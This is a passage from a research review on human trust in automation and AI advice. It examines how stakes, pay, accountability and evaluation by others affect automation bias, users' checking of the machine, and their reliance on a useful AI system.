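Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, also found a change in behaviour without a change in trust ratings, but in this study higher stakes were linked to more reliance on wrong advice. The 52 participants looked at "X-rays" of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided which ones had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

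One group read that the disease was mild, and the other that it was life-threatening and required invasive treatment. The second group could also earn a larger bonus, but had to be more accurate to get it. In the end, Johnson paid everyone the larger bonus.

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Median trust rating | 3.38 | 3.38 |
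| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (median) | 61% | 67% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice (median) | 42% | 33% |

With AI advice, the raised-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis and made more mistakes on the images the AI got wrong. The difference in the last row of the table is in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

The bonus rules make this result surprising. Someone who copied all the advice would get 70% right, which would earn part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Participants could have noticed that the AI wasn't accurate enough, because it was right on only 14 of the 20 practice images. Those offered the larger bonus therefore had a stronger reason to disagree with the AI, but they seem to have disagreed less.

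Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to check their own diagnoses, and that under pressure this uncertainty led them to defer to the AI. If so, they relied on the AI more because they lost confidence in themselves, without coming to trust it more.

The paper's abstract also reports that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took to decide. The estimates for the raised-stakes group support a weaker claim. People in the low-stakes group were more likely to keep a right answer when they took longer, but in the raised-stakes group extra time made almost no difference.

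The two groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The median rating of the task's importance was also 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the frightening story may not have made the task seem more important.

### When the machine also gets worse

In one experiment, trust did fall sharply under high risk. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch YouTube videos while it drove. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second, it rained heavily and the car swerved slightly four times. The researchers also told participants that they could lose half their pay if they drove badly.

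Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants took over the controls an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%.

It is impossible to tell whether the money contributed to this drop, because the car also swerved in the rain, which gave drivers a good reason to trust it less. On a third drive, much stronger swerves cut trust ratings by about a third with no added threat to drivers' pay, a drop similar to the one between the first two drives.

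Participants also took the first two drives in the same order. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because people usually trust automation more as they get used to it.

Two studies by Satterfield, in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, also had mixed results on whether people trusted an automated teammate less when risk was higher. But people did trust it less after seeing automation fail during training.

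### Do stakes make trust matter more?

Stakes could leave average trust unchanged but make it a better guide to what people do, as Mayer and colleagues' model implies.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) found some evidence for this. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. The researchers told the high-risk group, but not the low-risk group, that poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay.

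False alarms affected how people responded when the alarm sounded. To see whether trust was part of the reason, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. People's views of the system's purpose helped explain the link between false alarms and responses, but only in the high-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation with the same design, reports that people gave more reliable systems higher trust ratings.

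These results fit the idea that trust guides behaviour mainly when people have something to lose. But the researchers could not assign trust at random, so another factor might explain both the ratings and the behaviour. Each risk group also had only 44 people, so a link that appears in one group but not the other could be partly due to chance.

A financial stake may not be enough to link trust to behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey paid participants according to their performance and varied the reliability of an alarm. People responded more often to alarms they thought were reliable, but the researchers could not establish that trust explained why. Participants may instead have estimated how often the alarm was right and worked out when it was worth responding.

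### Stress, money and slow decisions

Without trust ratings, it is hard to know why an incentive changed reliance. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf combined a cash incentive with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. They randomly assigned participants to the stress and payment conditions.

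They then tried to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other, which alternated every ten rounds. Money and stress both affected decisions about relying on the better partner, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much, if any, effect on decisions about the worse partner.

Paying people may have changed how much they trusted the better partner or how carefully they weighed its advice, and the reliance data fit either explanation. People were slower to reject advice than to follow it, and those who were both stressed and paid decided most slowly. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret this as a sign of more deliberate thinking.

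Decision time is also a poor substitute for a trust rating. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, treats fast responses as a sign of trust and slow ones as a sign of doubt. But people on the high ramp took longer even though they trusted the aid as much as before. In Johnson's experiment, people with higher stakes took longer and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When the stakes change, people may take longer only because they want to get the answer right.

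### Betting on the machine

Another approach is to ask people to bet on their judgement of the system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether they had won. The questions were fictional because people had looked up the answers to real ones in an earlier version of the experiment.

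In the control group, the AI's confidence was always a useful guide. Another group saw the same kind of AI, except that it gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions. That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Their bets stayed lower even after the AI's confidence became a useful guide again.

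Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet to measure trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own verdict about its answer. A participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could say so and bet the full 10 cents. A high bet therefore shows that participants were confident in their judgement of the AI, not that they expected it to be right.

Bets also depend on how people feel about risk. A participant who cared only about her average winnings would bet 10 cents whenever she thought her verdict was probably right. The control group bet 7 cents on average, which shows that some people bet less for other reasons.

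Suppose Dana and Eli both decide that an answer is right. Dana is 90% sure, Eli is 70% sure, and Dana is more cautious with money. If p is the chance of being right, a bet of b cents wins (2p − 1) × b cents on average. To represent caution, subtract k × b², where k is larger for a more cautious person. The best bet is then:

b = (2p − 1)/(2k)

| | 70% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious (k = 0.08) | 2.5 cents | 5 cents (Dana) |
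| Less cautious (k = 0.04) | 5 cents (Eli) | 10 cents |

Dana and Eli both bet 5 cents, so a researcher who saw only their bets would think they trusted the answer equally. If Dana then bet 2.5 cents, she might have become less sure of the AI's answer or twice as cautious.

Random assignment solves part of this problem, because cautious people should be spread fairly evenly across the groups. But the five misleading answers also cost participants money, which could have made them more cautious. The lower bets may therefore overstate how much trust fell.

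Researchers could also separate belief from caution by asking participants to bet on draws from a jar with known odds. If Dana bets 5 cents on a draw from a jar where 90 of the 100 balls are winners, and also bets 5 cents on the AI's answer, she probably thinks the answer has about a 90% chance of being right.

The 2026 warning experiment by Ugarov and colleagues allows a similar comparison, because people bought protection both against known risks and after warnings. More people paid for protection after one kind of all-clear than after another, even though both kinds were certain to be true. Caution alone can't explain this difference, because there was no risk in either case.

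### How pay could change trust indirectly

Most of these experiments support what the acceptance rule implies, that people's reliance on a machine can change without a change in their trust. The Airbnb experiment also fits, since pay affected reliance much more than it affected credibility ratings. Pay can change reliance by changing people's effort, caution or confidence in their own answers, even if their opinion of the machine stays the same.

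But pay could also change trust by changing what people learn about the system. In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, 1,042 people found out halfway through that the model had been right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. Those who saw higher accuracy followed the model more afterwards and gave it higher trust ratings. If a bonus makes people check advice more carefully, they may discover more of the system's mistakes and, with good reason, trust it less.

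Users offered a bonus may also become better at the task. When Yin and colleagues looked at how individuals' trust changed, they found signs that people compare the model's accuracy with their own. A bonus that helped users improve could therefore make the same model seem less impressive.

The experiments with the clearest results gave people little chance to learn in this way. Everyone in the speed-dating study saw the model's score, whether or not they earned a bonus, and the aid in the virtual-reality study made no errors. Researchers could test this better by paying half of the participants for accuracy, letting everyone check the advice as much as they like, and regularly asking them how likely the next recommendation is to be right. If pay changes trust through learning, the two groups' estimates should start the same and move apart as people find errors. If pay only changes effort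 or caution, the groups' behaviour should differ while their estimates stay close.

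## Does expecting to be evaluated make users check the machine?

Expecting to be evaluated can make users check the machine more, but the effect seems to depend on what they expect to justify. In the main experiment, people who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance checked an automated aid more and made fewer errors, but those who expected to justify their speed or steering did not. Other studies, with professional pilots, students and doctors, had mixed results.

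Like a bonus, evaluation gives users something to lose by being wrong. But a bonus usually depends only on the answer, whereas someone who has to justify a decision may also have to explain how she reached it. If she followed the machine without checking anything else, she may struggle to do that, even if the machine was right. Evaluation might therefore encourage checking more directly than money does, and so reduce automation bias.

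### A flight task with an imperfect aid

Most of the early evidence comes from a simplified flight simulator, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The participant watches a screen with four parts. In the first, she uses a joystick to keep her aircraft on a moving target, which takes most of her attention. The second is a map, and she must press a button whenever the aircraft passes a marker, as if radioing her position. The third is a set of gauges. If a gauge enters its red zone, she has ten seconds to press the matching button, and if three do so at once, she must press a reset button instead. In the fourth, an automated aid announces these events and recommends a response.

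In one experiment, 80 students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, half of them with the aid and half without it. They had to respond to 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of these and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told participants that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right, so participants could have caught every error by checking the instruments.

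People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for people without it. The aid users also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them avoided all of these commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

The aid still improved performance overall:

| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
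|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 events the aid missed or got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid gained people about 11 correct responses and cost them about 6. Ideally, accountability would prevent the losses without giving up the gains.

Participants made these errors even though they thought the aid was imperfect. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. One possible reason they often failed to check it is that looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick, and the students, who received course credit for taking part, had little reason to make the extra effort.

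Skitka also asks why people follow a wrong instruction. They may not look at the other instruments, or they may look but give more weight to the aid. Making people check more often would solve only the first problem.

### Accountable for what?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people would make fewer of these errors if they expected to justify themselves. None of the 181 participants were pilots. The researchers told one group that the computer was not recording their performance. They told each of the other four groups that they would have to justify one aspect of their work, which was either their overall performance, their accuracy, their response speed or their target tracking.

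People who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, and checked the aid's messages against the instruments more often. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't reduce errors, and people in those two groups checked least often.

Someone who expects questions about her tracking has a reason to watch the target and let the aid monitor the gauges. If she expects questions about her speed, she can respond fastest by doing what the aid recommends without looking at anything else. The time limit in the hotel-review experiment similarly made people hurry and use the AI's advice less well. A company that holds control-room staff accountable for their response times could therefore get less checking than if it didn't evaluate them at all.

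Most people in an experiment assume that someone will look at their results. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, note that this made it hard for Skitka and her colleagues to vary people's sense of responsibility. Telling one group that nobody was recording their performance was a way around the problem, but it also made that group unusually free from evaluation. Announcing an interview might have a smaller effect in a workplace, where staff already expect their managers to notice mistakes.

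This concern doesn't apply to the differences between the four accountable groups. All four expected to justify something in an interview, so that expectation alone can't explain why only two of them checked more.

### Accountability or a clearer goal?

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) suggest that accountability may instead have worked by setting a goal and getting people to put more effort into it. When a researcher tells participants that they will have to justify their accuracy, they learn both that someone will question them and that accuracy is the goal. Knowing the goal might be enough to make them look at the gauges.

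The results partly fit this explanation, since people in each group seem to have concentrated on whatever the researchers asked about. But the group that had to justify their overall performance also checked more, even though "overall performance" doesn't single out accuracy. They may have taken it as an instruction to attend to everything on the screen.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the goal and the interview independently:

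| | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| No particular goal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "Accuracy matters most" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If a clear goal is enough to make users check, Groups 3 and 4 should check equally often, and both should check more than Groups 1 and 2. If expecting an interview by itself makes users check more, Group 4 should check more than Group 3. The interviewer would have to tell Groups 2 and 4 to expect the same general questions, because mentioning a question about accuracy would give Group 2 the goal as well.

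The experiment should also record how well people track the target. If accountability makes people try harder overall, they might check the gauges more without tracking the target less well. If it only redirects their attention, they should track it less well. Another group could earn a bonus for accuracy without expecting an interview. If the bonus increased checking as much as expecting an interview did, we would have less reason to think that having to explain oneself has a special effect.

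Pay experiments don't settle whether expecting to be evaluated makes users check the machine. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their film quiz to the accountability experiment, but they have no record of how much participants checked.

The distinction matters because setting a goal is much cheaper than interviewing people. A manager could tell staff that catching the system's errors is more important than speed, though it isn't clear that such an instruction works. In another flight experiment, Skitka's team compared people working alone with two-person crews, and prompted some participants to verify the aid's instructions. According to Kupfer and colleagues, a second crew member didn't reduce automation bias. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted.

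The crew result also shows that having another person present doesn't necessarily make someone accountable. A crewmate might notice an error, but might also assume the other person is watching the gauges. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Kupfer and colleagues suggest it can also happen when a person shares a task with a machine.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew a realistic simulator with the kind of electronic displays they used at work. They missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report correctly, although professional pilots might be expected to check their instruments whether or not a researcher plans to interview them. At one point, an automated message warned of an engine fire, and the pilots shut down the engine even though other indications showed that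 there was no fire.

The omission rate is higher than the 41% among students in the simpler task, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the events were different. Still, training and experience were not enough to prevent automation bias.

The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But when they looked back at the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also reported less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

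The researchers didn't assign pilots at random to feel accountable, so the pilots who did may have differed in other ways. For example, careful pilots might check their instruments out of habit and also be more likely to say they feel accountable. The study therefore doesn't establish that accountability works only if people feel it.

A hypothetical group of 20 pilots shows how this could produce both results. Ten are careful and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other ten check it 40% of the time. Feeling accountable doesn't change how often any of them check, but eight of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, compared with two of the others.

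| | Careful pilots | Other pilots | Average rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they feel accountable | 8 | 2 | 72% |
| Say they don't | 2 | 8 | 48% |
| Told they are accountable | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| Not told | 5 | 5 | 60% |

Pilots who report feeling accountable check much more often, even though the feeling doesn't make them check more. Random assignment puts equal numbers of careful pilots in the last two groups, so those groups check equally often.

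The link could also run in the opposite direction. If the researchers asked about accountability after the flight, pilots who had caught several problems might have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data (post hoc), which raises the risk that they picked out a pattern that arose by chance.

Accountability could still matter for pilots, even though imposing it had no significant effect. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, so pilots in the comparison group may also have felt judged. If so, the two groups differed little in how accountable they felt.

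Researchers could test this better by asking pilots before the flight how accountable they feel, changing that feeling in a randomly chosen group, and measuring whether those pilots then check the automation more.

### Telling people they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues came close to running this test in an experiment on hiring. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined that they worked in human resources. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. They then did the same for a second job.

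The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. The opening page showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to find the errors.

One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The researchers didn't actually ask them to justify their choices.

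| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported checking because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Good applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Good applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

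People who were told they were responsible reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose significantly better applicants. For the first job, a warning about errors nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened, but they spent about half as long on each applicant's general page as people with basic instructions did. For the second job, the warning made people look more closely at applicants' interview transcripts.

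This is only weak evidence against the idea that felt accountability makes people check, because the question about responsibility measured the feeling poorly. Participants had to say whether they had checked the dashboard because data-protection law made them feel responsible, which combines what they did, how they felt and why. People in the other groups hadn't read about the law, so they had a reason to disagree. The third group's higher rating might show only that they remembered their instructions.

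Each group also had only about 30 people, and the amount of checking varied greatly within groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People in every group chose more than four of the five good applicants on average, so their decisions had little room to improve.

Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages chose better applicants (the correlation was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). But the group that received a warning opened more pages without choosing significantly better applicants. As with the pilots, people who check a lot may be better at the task for other reasons, so extra checking would probably help less than these correlations suggest.

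### Different behaviour, but not always more checking

Accountability seemed to protect people from a less reliable aid in one simulated combat experiment. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

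This would fit the flight experiment if accountable participants caught more of the worse aid's errors. But the gap between people with the better aid and people with the worse one could also have closed because accountability made people distrust the better aid and lose some of its benefit. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 people, so the gap could also have disappeared partly by chance.

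Both concerns apply less to the flight experiment, which had more participants and recorded how often they checked. But even clear changes in behaviour don't always mean people are scrutinising the machine.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, asked whether accountability still has an effect when nobody in charge is present. He noted that in earlier studies the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed with participants, so they might have been responding to the researcher rather than to the prospect of explaining themselves.

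Wilkins had 40 participants play a 16-minute game in which each ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. They assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, and could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back in a similar way. Each hospital was busy while the other was quiet, so sharing could help both. Half the participants read that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. Wilkins told the others that a broken hard drive had prevented him from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story believable.

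| | Interview expected | No data collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

People who expected an interview lent the agent about 50% more staff. They treated three fewer patients themselves but helped the agent treat almost five more. The difference in total patients treated could have been due to chance. These results did not match Wilkins's prediction that accountable people would do better on every measure.

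León, Chiou and Wilkins titled a journal version of the study *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. The increased sharing may have come from genuine concern for the joint result, as Wilkins suggests. But people may also have shared because they expected an awkward question in the interview if they kept all the staff for their own hospital. The game had no wrong advice to catch, so it can't show whether accountable people would have checked the agent more.

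It also isn't clear how accountable they felt. When Wilkins asked how prepared they were to justify their decisions, people who expected an interview gave slightly lower ratings than the others (5.55 compared with 5.95 out of 7), but the difference wasn't significant. The question measures confidence as much as accountability, and people who thought hard about having to justify their decisions may have felt less prepared to do so.

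Participants expected an expert to question them later, but no authority figure sat in the room. The experiment shows that accountability can change behaviour without constant supervision, which is closer to how most workplaces operate. It doesn't show that people behave this way when they have no audience.

### When does accountability help?

Psychologists had found similarly mixed results in studies without machines. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability reduces biases in judgement, has no effect or makes them worse. They found that in most situations, accountability helped most when people learned about it before they decided and didn't know what their audience thought.

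Tetlock later described the conditions more fully in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He said accountability improves judgement when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

These conditions rest on the idea that people look for the easiest way to justify themselves. A student who knows which side of an argument her examiner favours can take that side. If she doesn't know, she has to consider several possible objections, and may discover a weakness in her own view. If she has already committed herself to a view, it is often easier to think of reasons why she was right.

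*Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability to a known audience could lead managers to emphasise information that the audience would accept, instead of the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department might favour numbers, while the creative department might favour empathy and personal judgement. Managers who have to justify a decision may lean further towards their own department's style.

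The same could happen with an automated aid. A doctor who expects to answer to a hospital manager may find it safest to agree with a new diagnostic system if the manager is known to be enthusiastic about it, or may ignore its good advice to protect her reputation if the manager is known to dislike it. Either way, she would have no strong reason to look more closely at the patient.

In the flight experiment, participants learned before they started that they would have to justify themselves, and they had no earlier decision to defend. Both conditions should encourage checking, but they also applied to the speed and tracking groups, which didn't check more. The effect therefore depends on what people are questioned about, as well as on the timing and the audience.

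The condition about past decisions could be a problem for many experiments on AI advice, in which people answer before they see the machine's answer. If participants then have to justify their final answer, they may feel some pressure to stick to their first one. An accountability experiment could compare this design with one that shows the advice from the start.

It also matters whether people answer for the result or for how they reached it. A doctor is accountable for the outcome if her supervisor asks whether her diagnosis was right, and for the process if the supervisor asks which tests she looked at. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier findings that accountability for the process improves performance but accountability for the outcome does not. They suggest this might explain why telling people they were responsible for a hiring decision had so little effect.

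This explanation is incomplete, because their instructions also told participants to verify the dashboard and to expect questions about their reasoning, and both concern the process. In the flight experiment, accountability for accuracy, which is an outcome, did work, perhaps because the instruments were always right. A participant who looked at them could be sure of getting the right answer, so being accountable for the outcome gave her a clear reason to check them. A recruiter can study an application carefully and still choose the wrong person, so she has less control over the outcome she has to defend.

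### Responsibility for an AI-assisted diagnosis

Recent AI systems have made the question more pressing, because laws and workplace rules often assume that a person will review the machine's recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the extent of automation bias appears to depend on accountability, the task and the interface design. But the newer experiments don't suggest that making a person responsible is enough.

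In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed doctors diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. For each case, a doctor gave a first diagnosis and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and explanation. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could change her answer.

The researchers randomly divided the doctors into four groups of 24. Doctors in the three responsibility groups read a statement about how responsibility was split between them and the AI's developers, and saw reminders before they confirmed each decision. One group had full responsibility, another shared it equally with the developers, and a third had "dynamic" responsibility, which drew attention to the doctor's role when she and the AI disagreed.

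| | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Giving doctors full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy, though the estimate is uncertain enough to allow an improvement or a decline of about nine percentage points. Doctors who shared responsibility equally were almost ten points less accurate than the control group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. These results fit the idea that people take less care when they share responsibility, but the experiment didn't measure how carefully the doctors examined each case.

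Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or one more correct diagnosis in every eight. It also did better than full or equal responsibility, so the benefit didn't come just from mentioning responsibility.

Liu and Wu probably calculated the confidence scores by comparing each doctor's average confidence with her overall accuracy. A low score would then mean that doctors knew roughly how many cases they had got right, but not necessarily which ones. If the scores were instead calculated case by case, a doctor who was 80% confident in a diagnosis would have a mismatch of 0.2 if she was right and 0.8 if she was wrong. To average 0.04 across ten cases, doctors would have needed to be almost certain whenever they were right and have almost no confidence whenever they were wrong.

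Parasuraman and Manzey's objection applies here too. The dynamic condition changed who was responsible, but it may also have worked as a well-timed reminder to think again. Researchers could test this by showing another group the same reminder at each disagreement without mentioning responsibility. If those doctors improved just as much, hospitals could get the benefit without changing who is liable for mistakes.

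Liu and Wu's procedure also gave doctors no chance to correct errors they shared with the AI, because the program moved straight to the next case when a doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's. Focusing on disagreements does make good use of limited time. Because the doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the experiment also doesn't show whether responsibility would make them examine a case properly if they saw the AI's answer first.

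None of these doctors expected to defend their diagnoses in an interview, and no patient could suffer from their mistakes. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a statement assigning responsibility, not the effect of having to explain a decision to a colleague or a court.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027, could help to separate the effects of accountability and trust. Participants predict demand for a product, with or without an AI forecasting tool. The researchers independently vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors, so they can test whether accountability changes how much people rely on a tool they already trust, and whether the effect is different for people who distrust it.

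## When does being judged put people off a useful system?

People use a helpful system less when an evaluator can see how much they rely on it and they expect this to count against them. They may also use it less if they expect to be blamed for its mistakes.

Evaluation can also make users check the machine, as in the flight simulator. Both checking and wanting to look independent can reduce how often people follow advice, so the overall rate isn't enough to distinguish them. Someone who checks more carefully should mainly reject wrong advice, whereas someone who wants to look independent has a reason to reject correct advice too.

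### An evaluator who can see the AI use

Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred photos into 16 categories for $10. For each photo, workers gave an answer, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

All the workers expected that a human-resources specialist would score them and that 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20. For about a third, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the scores should reflect how accurate a worker was likely to be if they repeated the task with the AI's help.

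| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photos | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 photos, workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer about two fewer times and got 1.35 fewer answers right. Even the other group used the AI too little, since anyone who always switched would have got about 85% right.

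The visible group didn't seem to check the advice more carefully. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and they spent no longer considering the AI's answer. Almog also calculated that if the other group had cancelled 14% of their switches at random, their gain from the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

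Almog tried to reassure half of the visible group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they used the AI no more than the other half. Some later said this had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

### Did workers have reason to worry?

After the task, Almog let workers choose a compliment for their public feedback on Upwork. When the feedback didn't mention AI use, 12% chose a sentence about having confidence in their own judgement, compared with 26% of workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more than average. This suggests they thought heavy AI use made them look unsure of themselves. However, Almog had reminded the latter group that heavy use might worry future employers, which may have caused some of their concern.

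He then asked 93 returning workers from the visible group to score other workers based on their final accuracy and AI use. The evaluators could earn more if the people they scored highly went on to do well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

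This penalty may be rational. Suppose Fay and Gus both finish with 80% right, but Fay switched on 10% of the photos and Gus on 40%. At least 70% of Fay's first answers must have been right, compared with possibly as few as 40% of Gus's. With just 50 photos, final scores depend partly on luck, so an employer could reasonably take Fay's stronger first answers as a sign that she will do better next time.

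Even so, the visible group seems to have overreacted. Under the returning workers' scoring, using the AI less than the other group did would have gained them about 1.5 points on average but lost them 2.7 through lower accuracy. The specialist may have scored differently, but the workers' instructions gave them no reason to expect a larger penalty.

Some of the reaction may have nothing to do with pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task for a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to find out whether they had won it. Half expected the caller to also compare their AI use with the average. This group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and were 2.7 points less accurate, so they reduced their chance of a bonus to avoid a slightly awkward conversation with a stranger. They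 were also more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call.

### How other people judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and others did. Reif, Larrick and Soll's earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes the comparisons. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help elsewhere or had no help, so the penalty isn't just for needing help.

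*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar penalty when the work was identical. Reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had written the code with AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The penalty depends partly on who is judging. In a hiring task that Reif and colleagues describe on the poster, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. Workers in an office full of AI users might therefore face a smaller penalty. But younger people, who tend to use AI more, are not necessarily more tolerant. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants read advertisements for imaginary family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and competent, and were less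 willing to book an appointment with them. These effects were stronger among younger participants.

How harshly people are judged for using AI also depends on the task. Reif and colleagues found a weaker penalty when AI was clearly useful for the work. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people criticise AI use much less for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising a schedule, than for social ones, where it can suggest that the user doesn't care. Yet Almog's workers still held back from using AI to sort blurred photos, a practical task for which it is clearly useful.

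Many of these judgements come from people who knew little about the user beyond their use of AI. A manager who has seen someone's work for years has better evidence, so the penalty may be smaller. Almog's attempt to reassure workers suggests that they may not expect a smaller penalty.

### Who takes the blame when the machine is wrong?

Users may also avoid a system because they expect to be held responsible for its mistakes. Observers can easily misjudge how much the user contributed to an outcome, especially when a good system largely determined it.

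Douer and Meyer measure a user's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about her action that remains once we know what the machine recommended. Her responsibility is 0% if she always follows an alarm and 100% if her actions are unrelated to it. If the alarm sounds half the time, and she does what it indicates 90% of the time whether it sounds or stays silent, her responsibility is about 47%.

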